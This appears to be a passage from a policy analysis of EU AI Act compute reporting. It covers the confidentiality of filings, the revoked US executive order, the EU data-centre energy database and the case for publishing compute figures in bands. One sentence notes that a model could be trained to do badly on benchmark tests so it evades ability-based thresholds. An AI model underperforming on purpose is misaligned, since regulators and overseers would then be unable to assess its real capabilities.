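National authorities receive coarser compute entries and must get them through the AI Office. They could still catch the first invented filing if the provider's description named the chip, because even exactly 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,000 MWh on H100s at 60% utilisation. They would miss the second because its compute and hardware entries would be too rough to compare with the energy figure.

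Researchers cannot see the non-public figures, so they cannot check them for errors. Their checks have worked well on published figures, including the doubtful compute figure for Model H in the Commission's annex. A similar error in a filing would remain until the provider or an AI Office analyst happened to find it.

Even a perfect compute figure would give the AI Office only part of the information it needs about what a model can do. Hooker (2024) argues that small models increasingly outperform larger ones and that compute thresholds ignore data quality and better training techniques. Erben and colleagues accept much of this critique, but reply that the Commission can designate a capable small model whatever its compute, so the threshold is needed only to identify the largest models. This reply works only if the AI Office finds those small models by other means, because their compute figures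 will not identify them.

Models that reason at length before answering make the problem harder, because a developer can improve a fairly small model's results by letting it do more computation for each request, and the training total doesn't include that computation. The study excludes it from the threshold because it happens after the developer has finished the model, often at another company.

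An alternative threshold based on cost would be roughly $7 million to match 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission would have to adjust it as computing gets cheaper and decide whether to count salaries and experiments. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but nobody can collect them before training ends, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Compute is the only one of the three measures that a regulator can know with reasonable accuracy before the model exists.

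### Two earlier cases of non-public reporting

The United States had a compute reporting rule before the EU's took effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models. According to Erben and colleagues, it also required companies to report the existence and location of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, and required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines. The reports went to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

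A cluster of that size would hold about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. With both reporting duties in place, a government could ask why a company with such a cluster had declared no large model. The EU collects figures on models but has no register of who could train them, so the AI Office has less information when a provider reports nothing.

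The EU's documentation duty is also more secure than the American rule, which one president could end with a signature. Changing the AI Act's duty takes new legislation or at least a delegated act that Parliament and the Council can block. Because companies reported only to the government under the American rule, it left no public series of compute figures for researchers to continue when it ended.

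The EU's database of data centres, which is still running, is the closer comparison. Operators of large sites report their energy and water use, but a 2024 law forbids the Commission and national governments from releasing the data for individual sites. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* that technology companies had lobbied for that rule on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to publish energy data, but outsiders cannot look up a particular site in the official database.

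In late September 2026 Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, filed a complaint about this under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information and binds the EU. Lighthouse Reports accuses the Commission of building a "wall of silence" around the industry. A compliance committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible. Lighthouse Reports also objects to the Commission's new efficiency label, which will grade data centres from A to G. The label uses ratios, so a very large site can earn a good grade without revealing how much electricity it uses. In the complaint, Lighthouse Reports calls this "a choice that favors the industry over public interest".

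The Commission's published totals put electricity use in Europe's data centres at 20.7 TWh in 2025, about as much as Croatia uses and less than a third of the International Energy Agency's figure of 70 TWh for the year before. Stanciuc notes that the Commission's data are incomplete, and the database covers only larger sites. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap each factor explains because they cannot see which sites are missing. The reported 26% growth in electricity use is just as hard to interpret, since some of it may come from more operators filing reports.

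The same dispute could arise over AI models. A model's training energy is arguably environmental information in the same sense as a data centre's, and someone could ask the AI Office for the figures it holds. The Office could refuse, citing trade secrecy, as the Commission might for a data centre. It could also reply that it holds none, because it collects figures only when it needs them and the provider still has the Form.

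### Whether to publish

The main argument for publishing filed figures is accuracy. Researchers could compare them with their own estimates, find errors in both and stop relying on guesses that may be wrong by a factor of three. Companies that buy AI services could report their footprint without negotiating for the data. The public could judge whether the threshold covers the right models. Providers would probably also take more care over their arithmetic if they expected readers to check it.

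The commercial reasons for secrecy, which developers also give for leaving figures out of their cards, are strongest for detailed entries such as parameters and hardware days. The AI Office needs these details to check a filing, and providers might describe their methods less frankly if competitors could read them. Security is also a reason to withhold a cluster's location, but a total in FLOP or megawatt-hours does not reveal it.

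These objections are much weaker for a rounded total. If the Commission published training compute in bands, such as 1 to 3 × 10^25 and 3 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP, each band would be narrower than the range around Epoch AI's most confident estimates. Competitors would learn a little more than they can already infer, and researchers could check their estimation methods against the published bands. Delaying publication would further reduce the commercial harm. The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, so if that pace continues, a figure released after two years will describe a model trained with 1/16 to 1/25 of the compute used for the newest ones.

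Providers can choose what to include in their energy figures, so a published ranking would favor the providers that included the least. Publishing individual energy entries before the Commission sets a common method could therefore make the public less well informed, and would give careful providers a reason to include less. The Commission would not have to wait to publish compute figures, because providers already have an annex to follow and a 30% margin.

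Publishing aggregates would avoid the ranking but could still reveal individual providers' figures. If only two providers had trained models above 10^26 FLOP and the Commission published their combined energy use, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. The Commission would have to combine enough providers to prevent this. The data-centre totals show that it would also have to publish how many providers the sum covers and how many it leaves out. A yearly count of models in each compute band would be safer than a sum and more useful for judging the threshold.

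Either kind of publication would require the AI Office to collect the figures regularly, not only when a case arises. Its August requests suggest that it can write to many providers at once. Publishing a provider's entry against its wishes would probably require a change in the law because of the confidentiality rules in Article 78. The Act already requires the Commission to publish the list of systemic-risk models, so publishing that list needs no change in the law.
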